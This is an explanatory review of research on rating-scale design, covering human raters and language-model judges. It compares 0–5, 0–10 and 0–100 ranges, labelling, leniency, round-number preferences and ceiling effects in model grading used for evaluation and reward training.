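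Studies have found that people use a small number of levels when rating. McKelvie asked raters how uncertain they were about each mark on a line, and the average margin of uncertainty implied about five distinguishable levels. Matell and Jacoby found that people used about half the points on scales of up to 19 points, or about nine at most.

Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, asked members of the public eight questions by telephone. One group of 300 people used a 5-point scale, another of 250 used a 7-point scale, and a third of 185 used a 10-point scale. People used an average of 2.9, 3.6 and 4.0 different points respectively, according to *Do people use all response options*, an article from the consultancy MeasuringU. The questions were similar, so people had little reason to use the whole scale.

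After Dawes converted the scores to a common 10-point scale, the 5- and 7-point groups had the same mean, and the 10-point group's mean was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the score distributions barely differed among the three groups.

Longer scales help more when most ratings are favourable. MeasuringU reanalysed a 2019 study in which 54 to 66 people per group rated car insurance websites on two questions. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the chance that two randomly chosen ratings are the same.

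| Points | Ratings at the top score | Two ratings match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 51% |
| 5 | 59% | 42% |
| 7 | 34% | 26% |
| 11 | 30% | 19% |

Increasing the scale from 5 to 7 points removed much of the ceiling effect, but extending it to 11 made little further difference to the top score. The groups are small, and the extra distinctions may not be accurate even though there are fewer ties.

### Words on every point or only at the ends

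Krosnick and Presser report that various studies found higher reliability when every point had a word label. But MeasuringU describes early experiments on rating jobs that found no gain, and Lewis and Sauro note that a 2004 study by Weng found a gain in only one of its two data sets. Some experiments also split the fully labelled question into two steps, asking first for a direction and then for a strength, so the steps rather than the labels may explain the improvement in those cases.

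Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, randomly assigned 1,207 Belgian men to agree–disagree scales of 4 to 7 points, with labels on every point or only at the ends. Labelling every point led to more agreement, fewer extreme answers and fewer contradictions, such as agreeing both that one loves a brand and that it is very bad. Adding a level of agreement produced more contradictions when only the ends had labels, but not when every point did. The share of people agreeing ranged from 23% to 61% across the formats and two statements about trying or buying a product.

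In their second experiment, they asked 226 British people how much they liked activities such as shopping or going to the gym, on a five-point scale, and how likely they were to do each one in the next two weeks, from 0% to 100%. For all nine activities analysed, liking predicted intention better when only the ends of the five-point scale had labels. This may be partly because a percentage scale also has meanings only at its ends.

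These labels express agreement, whereas a grader's labels can describe the work itself, as in "done, with a minor error". People's tendency to agree with statements has no obvious equivalent when they choose between descriptions of work. The case for clear meanings applies to both kinds of label, because a rater who knows what a 2 stands for doesn't have to invent a definition.

The numbers labeling a scale's points can also change the scale's meaning. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) compared two eleven-point scales, one from 0 to 10 and the other from −5 to +5. Average ratings were lower on the −5 to +5 scale, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the effect may depend on the question.

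The recommendation to use seven points comes partly from research on scales with a neutral middle. *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* found seven points more accurate than three, five or nine for attitudes such as liking and disliking. A grade that runs from useless to perfect has no neutral point, so there is less reason to expect seven points to work best for it.

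### Ratings of machine-written language

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have moved towards longer scales. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the annual WMT evaluation campaign used a five-point scale in 2006. In 2013, Graham and colleagues compared a five-point scale with a continuous 1–100 scale for rating how fluent translations were. They found that raters were more consistent on the continuous scale, and attributed this to eliminating individual raters' preferences. WMT made continuous ratings its official measure in 2017.

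These evaluations rely on removing careless raters. Researchers mix in deliberately bad translations and check whether each worker scores them lower. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), which applies 0–100 ratings to chatbots, calls this quality control possibly the most important reason to use a continuous scale. The checks can exclude many workers and their ratings. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), workers who passed supplied 6,606 of 13,214 ratings. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), about 20% of workers passed.

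WMT scores also serve a different purpose from rewards. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) notes that WMT's main aim is to rank translation systems. No single score needs an absolute meaning for that, and averaging many ratings of each system reduces random error. A policy often gets only one grade for each attempt, so the success of 0–100 scales at ranking systems is weak evidence that a single grade on such a scale is precise.

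Some translation researchers use a fine numeric scale but describe only a few levels of it. In *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024), three people scored each translation from 0 to 100, but the instructions defined only five levels: 0, 1–34, 35–67, 68–99 and 100. A rater could still record that one translation in the 68–99 band was better than another, even though the instructions did not define individual scores within the band.

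RankME, a method introduced by Novikova and colleagues in 2018, combines continuous scores with direct comparison. Raters see several outputs side by side and score them relative to a reference with a fixed value. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that RankME made human ratings significantly more consistent. Much of that improvement may come from the comparison. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, cite several studies in which people rated employees more accurately when they compared them with one another.

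### Leniency, rounding and school marks

Managers seldom give low ratings. Rilke and Sliwka collected ten published distributions of employee ratings on five-point scales, and in none of them did more than 9% of employees fall in the bottom two levels. In one sample, 81% of employees received a 3 and 14% a 4, so two employees chosen at random would have the same rating 68% of the time. In another, half received a 4 and about a third a 5, so two would have the same rating 38% of the time.

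Some of this leniency comes from concern for the person being rated. Rilke and Sliwka describe an experiment in which workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, and supervisors rated each worker from 0 to 100 after seeing one of the worker's ten pages. For the same visible performance, supervisors gave 9.7 points more when the rating determined the worker's bonus.

People who can choose any number also tend to round, which Krosnick and Presser note is difficult to prevent. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten uses at most 11 of the 101 scores on a 0–100 scale. This loses little information if the ratings cover the whole scale, because ten levels keep nearly all the variance. It loses more if lenient raters stay between 60 and 100, because rounding then leaves only five scores.

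School marks may encourage such a narrow range. In many American schools 60 is the lowest passing mark, so grades A to D share the top 40 points. At British universities, 70 usually earns the highest class. A mark of 75 is therefore a mediocre C in the American system but excellent work in the British one, and a prompt that asks only for a score out of 100 doesn't specify which to use.

Group normalisation cancels the narrower range, but it can't separate good work from better work when both get 85.

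### Which findings could apply to models

The loss from grouping follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any rater. Borderline cases are also unstable for any rater. Krosnick and Presser cite studies by Kuncel in which people whose opinion lay near the line between two options were more likely to switch on a second occasion. Random error in a model's grades would have the same effect.

Models could also pick up people's habits of language, since they learn from text that people wrote. If people rarely distinguish a 76 from a 77, models have little text from which to learn the difference. Text full of generous appraisals and round school marks could also make some scores more probable than others. Rilke and Sliwka propose this explanation for leniency after finding that GPT-5-mini rated company bosses much as managers rate employees, but they did not test it by varying the training text.

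In their experiment, GPT-5-mini's ratings did not show the leniency that people showed out of concern for the worker. When they gave the model the supervisors' information, telling it about the bonus changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Its ratings also followed the evidence far more consistently than people's did. The page score and the bonus condition together explained 99% of the variance in the model's ratings, compared with 27% for people. However, the task was to estimate one percentage from another, which is easier than judging the quality of an essay or a negotiation.

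There is no clear reason why the limit of seven should apply to models. Miller's argument concerns human memory, and a model has the scale in its prompt each time it grades. Krosnick and Presser also expect very long scales to encourage "satisficing", in which people save effort by settling for an acceptable answer. A model that grades each output in a separate request doesn't tire between the first and the thousandth. Preston and Colman's preference ratings aren't a reason to avoid 0–100 either, because a format doesn't need to be quick or pleasant for a model to use.

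Human retest reliability doesn't predict a model's either. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had models rate metaphors on qualities such as familiarity in two separate sessions. GPT-4o-mini's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 through the API, but at 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. Switching between the API and the website changed the correlation more than any change in scale length did in Preston and Colman's study.

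Long scales may also cause problems for models that they don't cause for people. A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits. Some models write 87 as a single token, and others write it as an 8 followed by a 7. When the digits are separate tokens, the model fixes the tens digit before it produces the units digit, and a first digit of 1 could be the start of 1, 12 or 100.

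## Agreement with human ratings on different number ranges

To find which scale suits a model judge, researchers have it score the same outputs on several scales and compare each set of scores with human ratings. Two such tests used summaries from the same dataset, but scores on ten-point scales agreed least with human ratings in one and most in the other.

### People and models on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

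Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item on all three scales, with fractions allowed. The students used each scale in a separate session, at least about a week apart, which made it harder to remember earlier scores. For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

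| Benchmark | What raters score | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | a decision in a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | summary of a news article | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
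| MT-Bench | a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale agreed most closely with human ratings overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The scales rank in the same order by average error as a share of the range: 11.1% on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10.

The figures for all 150 items overstate agreement within individual benchmarks. Averaging the six benchmarks instead gives 0.72, 0.67 and 0.69. Pooling the items adds the large differences between benchmarks, so a judge that scores most texts near 0 for toxicity and most summaries near 4 for quality gets credit for that difference, even if it can't distinguish one summary from another. The rows for single benchmarks are therefore the better guide to training. On the 0–5 scale, SummEval and STS-B have almost the same average error, about 10% of the range, but their ICCs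 are 0.58 and 0.91.

MT-Bench is the only benchmark on which the 0–10 scale agreed best with human ratings. Its original judge also used a ten-point scale, so the models' training data may include many grades in roughly that format. This explanation is a guess, and 25 items are too few to test it.

#### How much of the gap comes from the students

The low agreement on 0–10 may have as much to do with the students as with the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales, whereas the students agreed with one another least on 0–10. When Li and colleagues split the students by gender, the men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Both comparisons use the same model scores, so the larger fall must come from how these six men used the 0–10 scale.

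The results for single models look at first like strong support for 0–5:

| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

All six models agreed better with the students on 0–5 than on 0–10. But every model was compared on the same 150 items and with the same human averages, so the six results aren't independent. Anything odd about the students' 0–10 session would lower agreement on that scale for all six models. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. GPT-4o agreed better with the students on its worst scale than Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek or Mistral did on their best.

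#### How precise the figures are

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Treating each ICC as an ordinary correlation gives rough 95% intervals of 0.80 to 0.89 on 0–5 and 0.74 to 0.86 on 0–10 for the pooled results. The difference between the scales is somewhat more certain than this overlap suggests, because the same items were rated on both. Intervals based on only 25 items are very wide. For SummEval, they are about 0.26 to 0.79 on 0–5 and 0.10 to 0.72 on 0–10.

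The researchers ran Llama and Gemini again at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Llama's agreement on 0–10 varied between 0.69 and 0.75, and Gemini's on 0–100 between 0.70 and 0.78, with no steady trend in either case. These swings give another idea of the noise, and they are as large as most of the gaps between scales. The 0–10 scale came last in five of the eight comparisons, which only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that temperature leaves the order of the scales mostly unchanged.

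### One judge compared with itself

If a scale only relabelled a judgment the model had already made, the model's scores on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 would match once converted to a common range. Li and colleagues tested this on 5,497 items from the six benchmarks. The table gives the ICC among each model's three sets of scores for three of the models.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
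|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| ToxiGen | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| MoralChoice | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| SummEval | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| MT-Bench | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

Consistency was high for similarity, toxicity and moral choices. It was lower for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, which is closer to what a developer would want a judge to reward. GPT-4o scored 0.822 on MT-Bench, and Gemini scored 0.895 on SummEval. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. Mistral was very consistent on TruthfulQA, yet its overall agreement with people was the lowest of the six models.

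Part of the inconsistency is probably due to sampling randomness. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so two runs on the same scale would also have differed, but the study includes no repeated runs for comparison.

Two other studies support the same conclusion without using human ratings. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that moving GPT-5-mini from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale shifted its score by more than a tenth of the range for 5% of answers to maths problems and 20% of answers to prompts with explicit formatting or content constraints. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) tested small models and GPT-3.5, and found that scores on a 1–5 scale matched scores on a 1–10 scale better than they matched a five-level scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

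### GPT-4 on 1–5, 1–10 and 1–100

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) wanted finer scales because ties between outputs are undesirable in evaluation. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 score summaries from SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Experts had already rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

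The researchers tried whole numbers on three ranges, plus two ways of adding levels to the 1–5 scale. In one, GPT-4 could attach "weak" or "strong" to its number, which lowered or raised it by 0.33. In the other, it wrote decimals such as 3.33 or 3.67 directly. They also tested each format by sampling ten scores and averaging them. The table gives the Kendall correlation with the experts, averaged over the four qualities.

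| Format | Distinct scores | One score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with "weak" or "strong" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in thirds | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With a single score, agreement with human ratings was highest on the 1–10 scale and lowest on 1–5. Adding levels helped at first, but going from 10 to 100 lowered agreement. The number of levels can't be the whole explanation, since two formats with the same 13 values differed in agreement by 0.044, about half the gap between 1–5 and 1–10. GPT-4 did better with the format that writes scores like "3.67" than with the one that writes them like "weak 4".

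The best format also depended on the quality being rated. For coherence it was 1–100, with an agreement of 0.463. For relevance, agreement on the 1–100 scale was 0.339, level with the plain 1–5 scale and far below the 0.462 for 1–10. Thirds did best for factual consistency and fluency. Stureborg and colleagues say they don't know why the qualities differ, but they take it as a sign that settings tuned for one quality may not carry over to another.

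Averaging ten scores reversed the order, putting 1–5 first. An average of ten whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take 41 values, so it breaks most of the ties. The gain for 1–5 suggests that ties had lowered its agreement with human ratings more than poor judgment had. But the comparison also changed the temperature, from 0 for single scores to 1 for averaged ones, and the researchers suspect that this explains why averaging hurt some of the finer scales.

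Their table has no confidence intervals either, but the sample is much larger. For 1,600 independent summaries, the margin of error on one Kendall correlation would be about 0.03, so the 0.089 gap between 1–5 and 1–10 is unlikely to be due to chance on this dataset. The 0.015 gap between thirds and 1–10 easily could be.

#### The unused part of the 1–100 scale

A histogram of 64,000 scores helps explain why the 1–100 scale did no better than the 1–10 scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost never gave scores from 1 to 60, and most of their scores fell between 70 and 100. They chose 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92. Stureborg and colleagues note the resemblance to school marks. Because the models relied on a handful of the 100 available scores, the scale's effective resolution can't have been much higher than that of a ten-point scale.

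### Why the studies disagree about ten-point scales

On SummEval, Li and colleagues found an ICC of 0.582 for 0–5 and 0.463 for 0–10. Stureborg and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.339 for 1–5 and 0.428 for 1–10. The two studies differ in at least five ways that could affect these results.

The SummEval prompt in the 2026 study allowed decimals such as 3.5, so a judge using the 0–5 range could place a summary between 3 and 4. The 2024 prompts for 1–5 and 1–10 required whole numbers, which kept GPT-4 from doing this on 1–5. Letting GPT-4 score in thirds of a point closed 83% of the gap between 1–5 and 1–10, so the whole-number requirement is the best-supported explanation for the poor result on 1–5.

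More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models released in 2026 score texts for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning on 16 scales. Switching between scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points moved the average score by 13% of the range when the models had to write whole numbers, and by 7% when they could use decimals. So about half of the apparent effect of range on a whole-number scale may come from the number of scores available.

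Fractional scores don't fully explain why 0–5 beat 0–10, though. The prompts that Li and colleagues print for STS-B, ToxiGen, MoralChoice and TruthfulQA don't mention decimals. In their worked examples, the model scores for these four benchmarks are all whole numbers, whereas those for SummEval and MT-Bench include 4.1 and 2.6. The judges may therefore have treated 0–5 as six whole numbers on the four benchmarks, and it still beat 0–10 on each of them.

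Ties lower Kendall's correlation more than they lower the ICC. Suppose a judge's scores would match human ratings perfectly, but it has to round them to the five well-placed levels described earlier. Its ordinary correlation with the ratings is still 0.96, but its Kendall correlation drops to 0.77 if ties count fully against it, or 0.88 in the version that partly corrects for them. If the judge instead rates 60% of outputs 5, 35% of them 4 and the rest 3, the two Kendall figures are about 0.5 and 0.7. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 are therefore at a disadvantage in the 2024 study that they wouldn't have had in the 2026 one.

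The ICC, however, falls when one group's ratings are consistently higher than another's, so it would be lower on 0–10 than on 0–5 if the judges were more generous than the students only on 0–10. The average error on SummEval rose from 10% to 12% of the range, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tables don't give rank correlations for each scale. A low Kendall correlation is a bigger concern for training by group-relative advantage, which ignores such offsets.

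The students scored every item again on each scale, so both the human ratings and the judge's ratings changed with the scale. The 2024 study compared every format with one fixed set of expert ratings, so any difference between formats must come from GPT-4. The expert ratings were on a 1–5 scale, which might have favoured GPT-4 when it used the same scale, but its 1–5 ratings agreed with them least.

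Li and colleagues asked the judge for four separate quality scores and an overall score in one response, while Stureborg and colleagues asked about one quality at a time when comparing scales. Elsewhere in their paper, they found that when GPT-4 scored several qualities together, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the experts' scores. Moving coherence from first to last in the list also lowered GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts from 0.40 to 0.37.

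**The age of the models** probably matters least. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six more recent models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on SummEval. The best judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.57 on a 1–10 scale and 0.47 on a 1–5 scale. A different model was best on each scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, but it does show that newer models don't always do worse with ten points.

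None of the studies changed these features one at a time. The SummEval result against 0–10 also used 25 summaries and could be chance. The 2024 result favouring 1–10 over whole numbers from 1 to 5 used the full dataset and has some support from the newer models. For summaries, then, the evidence against whole numbers from 1 to 5 is stronger than the evidence against ten-point scales.

### Choosing a range for each judge and task

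Liu and colleagues compared five ranges: 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. Across 30 combinations of a dataset and a model, every one of the five had the highest rank correlation with human ratings at least once. Their results for the best judge on each dataset show how often 1–5 and 1–10 trade places:

| Dataset | What the judge scores | Examples | 1–5 | 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | summaries | 6,400 | 0.469 | 0.566 |
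| WMT MQM | translations | 150,347 | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| WildBench | open-ended answers | 246 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| HelpSteer2 | an assistant's answers | 101,620 | 0.409 | 0.385 |
| TopicalChat | replies in a conversation | 2,160 | 0.468 | 0.446 |
| ROSCOE | chains of reasoning | 151 | 0.264 | 0.077 |

The researchers picked the best judge for each column after seeing its results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The best judge's agreement with human ratings is higher on 1–5 for HelpSteer2 and on 1–10 for WMT MQM, though by only 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. Sampling error can't explain this difference between the datasets, because each has more than 100,000 examples.

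Liu and colleagues tested choosing a rating range by trying several on examples with human ratings. For each of 24 combinations of a dataset and a model, they chose the range that worked best on one part of the data and measured agreement on another. The chosen ranges had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.187 with human ratings, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5.

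The improvement over 1–10 is therefore only about 0.005, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. The procedure could also choose between hard and soft scores, while both fixed options used soft scores, so even this gain may not come from the range. Using the test results themselves to pick the best option in each case would give 0.257. The procedure missed most of that further gain, perhaps because the validation data were a poor guide or because the best test result in each case was partly luck.

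The procedure looks better when the combinations are weighted by their number of examples, with a correlation of 0.167 compared with 0.100 for 1–10 and 0.027 for 1–5. It seems most useful for avoiding a bad range on a large dataset. All these correlations are low, however, and a better judge might raise them more than a better range would.

Even the numbers printed on an otherwise unchanged scale can affect agreement. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models score the coherence of SummEval summaries on a five-point scale and only changed how the points were numbered. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings for two of the models:

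| Numbering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

Llama did best with 3–7 and Qwen with 1–5. The 95% margins are mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, so the largest differences aren't due to chance. Those differences are also larger than the gap between 1–5 and 1–10 in the 2024 study. They further complicate the dispute over ten-point scales, because the students and models in the 2026 study used scales starting at 0, while GPT-4 used scales starting at 1.

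The range may matter less when stronger models make easy judgments. In tests by Jo and colleagues, the correlation with human ratings of film reviews was between 0.87 and 0.95 for every model and scale. Three-point scales with whole numbers had the lowest correlations, at 0.87 to 0.90.

Political leaning gave the opposite result. The human labels for this task were only "left", "centre" and "right", and the researchers measured how well the judge's scores sorted sentences into those three groups. On whole-number scales, the average result fell from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21, where 1 is perfect. Even an excellent judge would score below 1, because the labels describe the outlet that published each sentence rather than the sentence itself. A three-point scale matches three categories exactly, but it can't rank film reviews within a category. A developer who tests scales on human ratings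 therefore needs a measure that fits how the scores will be converted into rewards.

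## Where judges put their scores: ceilings, round numbers and end points

A judge that can give a hundred different scores may use only a handful. GPT-4 did this in tests by Stureborg and colleagues, where it favoured 90 and 95. The scores a judge favours depend on the model, the task and the scale's end points.

### One judge on thirteen scales

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, then grade its own answers on thirteen scales that differed only in their end points. They told it to give one number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality. The grading prompt included a reference answer where the benchmark had one, but didn't describe any score levels. The researchers converted every score to 0–100 and counted how often a score differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale.

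Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The rates for individual scales, calculated from the published counts, vary a good deal:

| Scale | Scores more than 10 points from their 0–5 value |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 9.6% |
| 0–50 | 10.0% |
| 0–1000 | 10.2% |
| 0–100 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% |
| 0–1 | 15.6% |
| 3–15 | 15.7% |
| 0.3–0.7 | 19.4% |
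| 0.74–1.48 | 24.0% |

For the scales a developer is most likely to choose, the rate is therefore nearer 10%. But the rate counts only moves of more than 10 points, so it leaves out common changes such as 5 out of 5 to 9 out of 10, which is a move of exactly 10 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, only 6% of scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, yet the average fell from 97.4 to 93.3.

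With two more benchmarks added, the average rate was 19.9% on four benchmarks that call for judgment, such as writing, and 11.8% on four with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But Arena-Hard, one of the judgment benchmarks, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than three of the four checkable benchmarks.

#### Scale effects and ordinary noise

Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but they report no repeated gradings on a single scale, so some of the 14.2% might have moved even without a change of scale.

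If the judge is about equally noisy on all the scales, noise can't account for much more than the 9.6% seen on 0–10, so the 24% on 0.74–1.48 must include a real effect of the scale. The rates near 10% could be mostly noise.

Changes in averages are better evidence, because random errors in hundreds of scores largely cancel. The four-point drop on Arena-Hard is probably real. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the averages on the six scales starting at 0 differ by only about two points. GPT-5-mini's MATH-500 answers average 86.5 on the 0–5 scale in the paper's main comparison, but 97.8 on the same scale in its comparison of eight answering models. Something other than the scale must explain that gap, perhaps a new set of answers.

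### How a favourite number changes the reward

On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of answers. It did much the same on a 6.0–7.0 scale, where 77.9% of answers got a 7.0. Kim and colleagues also tried 6.2–7.2, which has the same width. The most common score was still 7.0, which went to 58.5% of answers, but the maximum was now 7.2. The conversion to a common range therefore gives:

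(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.80

An answer that would have earned 100 on the 6.0–7.0 scale earns 80 on this one, because the judge repeated its most common score instead of adjusting it to keep the answer at the same position on the scale.

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Value after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |
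| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |
| 0.74–8.74 | 8.74 | 25.6% | 100 |

On the 6.2–7.2 scale, an average of 81.5% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–100 scale, compared with 16.0% on the 6.0–7.0 scale. An awkward maximum doesn't always cause this problem. On the 1.3–2.04 scale, the judge usually wrote 2.04, and when it wrote 2.0, the score still converted to 95. A preference for round numbers can't fully explain the problem, because 4.6 is no rounder than 4.7. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

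If every good attempt got 7.0, group normalisation would cancel the shift. The shift would do harm if the judge gave 7.0 to some excellent attempts and 7.2 to others that were no better, because that gap is a fifth of the range. It would also matter if the pass mark were 90, because a 7.0 would miss it.

The 0.74–8.74 scale had far fewer full marks, but only 10.2% of its scores differed by more than 10 points from the corresponding 0–100 scores. The unusual maximum seems to have broken up exact ties without moving most scores far. The study doesn't test whether the resulting small differences reflect differences in quality.

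The language of the grading prompt also affects how often GPT-5-mini awards the maximum score. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, it gave English answers full marks 34% of the time when the prompt was in English, 22% in Korean, 14% in Chinese and 39% in Japanese.

#### Telling the judge when to award the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and scores in between to partly correct ones. The table gives the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that were more than 10 points from their value on the 0–5 scale.

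| Benchmark | Range only | Allowed scores listed | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 65% | 25% | 3% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 84% | 67% | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 94% | 81% | 29% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93% | 83% | 54% |
| Arena-Hard (open requests) | 97% | 94% | 72% |

Explaining the maximum score worked best where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. It restored full marks, with 95% of MATH-500 answers getting the maximum of 7.2. The instruction therefore corrects the conversion problem, but most scores are still at the ceiling.

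#### Differences between judges

Seventeen judges graded GPT-5-mini's answers to GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, on two scales, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. In this selection, "right over wrong" is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The average move is given in points out of 100.

| Judge | Right over wrong | Moved more than 10 points | Average move |
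|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

Stronger judges tended to be more stable, but stability and accuracy are separate properties. Gemma 3 4B distinguished right from wrong better than Qwen3 8B, yet its scores moved almost seven times as far. A developer who tests for only one could pick a judge that does poorly on the other.

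The ranking of models was much more stable than individual scores. On both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini ranked eight answering models in the same order on all six scales tested. However, each model's average score covered hundreds of answers, and the averages on Arena-Hard ranged from 42 to 96. One policy's attempts at a single task are likely to be much closer together.

### Full marks and tied groups

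If each of a policy's attempts had a 78.9% chance of full marks, independently of the others, all eight attempts in a group would get full marks 0.789⁸ = 15% of the time. In a group of four, all would get full marks 39% of the time. At least 62% of pairs of attempts would tie.

Attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the real rate of ties is probably higher. Suppose each attempt has a 95% chance of full marks on the easier 70% of tasks and a 41% chance on the rest. The overall share of full marks is still about 79%, but 46% of groups of eight now tie at the top.

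A ceiling effect doesn't account for all of the 78.9%. Two correct answers to a maths problem may both deserve full marks, and the figure comes from one answer per question by a fairly strong model.

Grades for wrong answers give clearer evidence of a ceiling. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by models, of which four were correct and five wrong. Four judges graded the solutions from 1 to 10 and were told to give a 10 only if a solution was completely correct and rigorous. The two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the range, but the two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, put most of theirs near 10 even though half the solutions were wrong.

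Both Qwen3 judges scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average score for the same problem. This can happen when a few very low scores pull the average below the many scores near the ceiling. Training with group-relative advantage would reinforce those wrong solutions.

Despite the ceiling, the larger Qwen3 judge ranked solutions almost as well as the larger GPT-OSS judge, scoring a correct solution above a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 71%. Son and colleagues averaged 64 gradings of each solution, which separates many solutions that would tie if each were graded only once.

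#### Where the ceiling comes from

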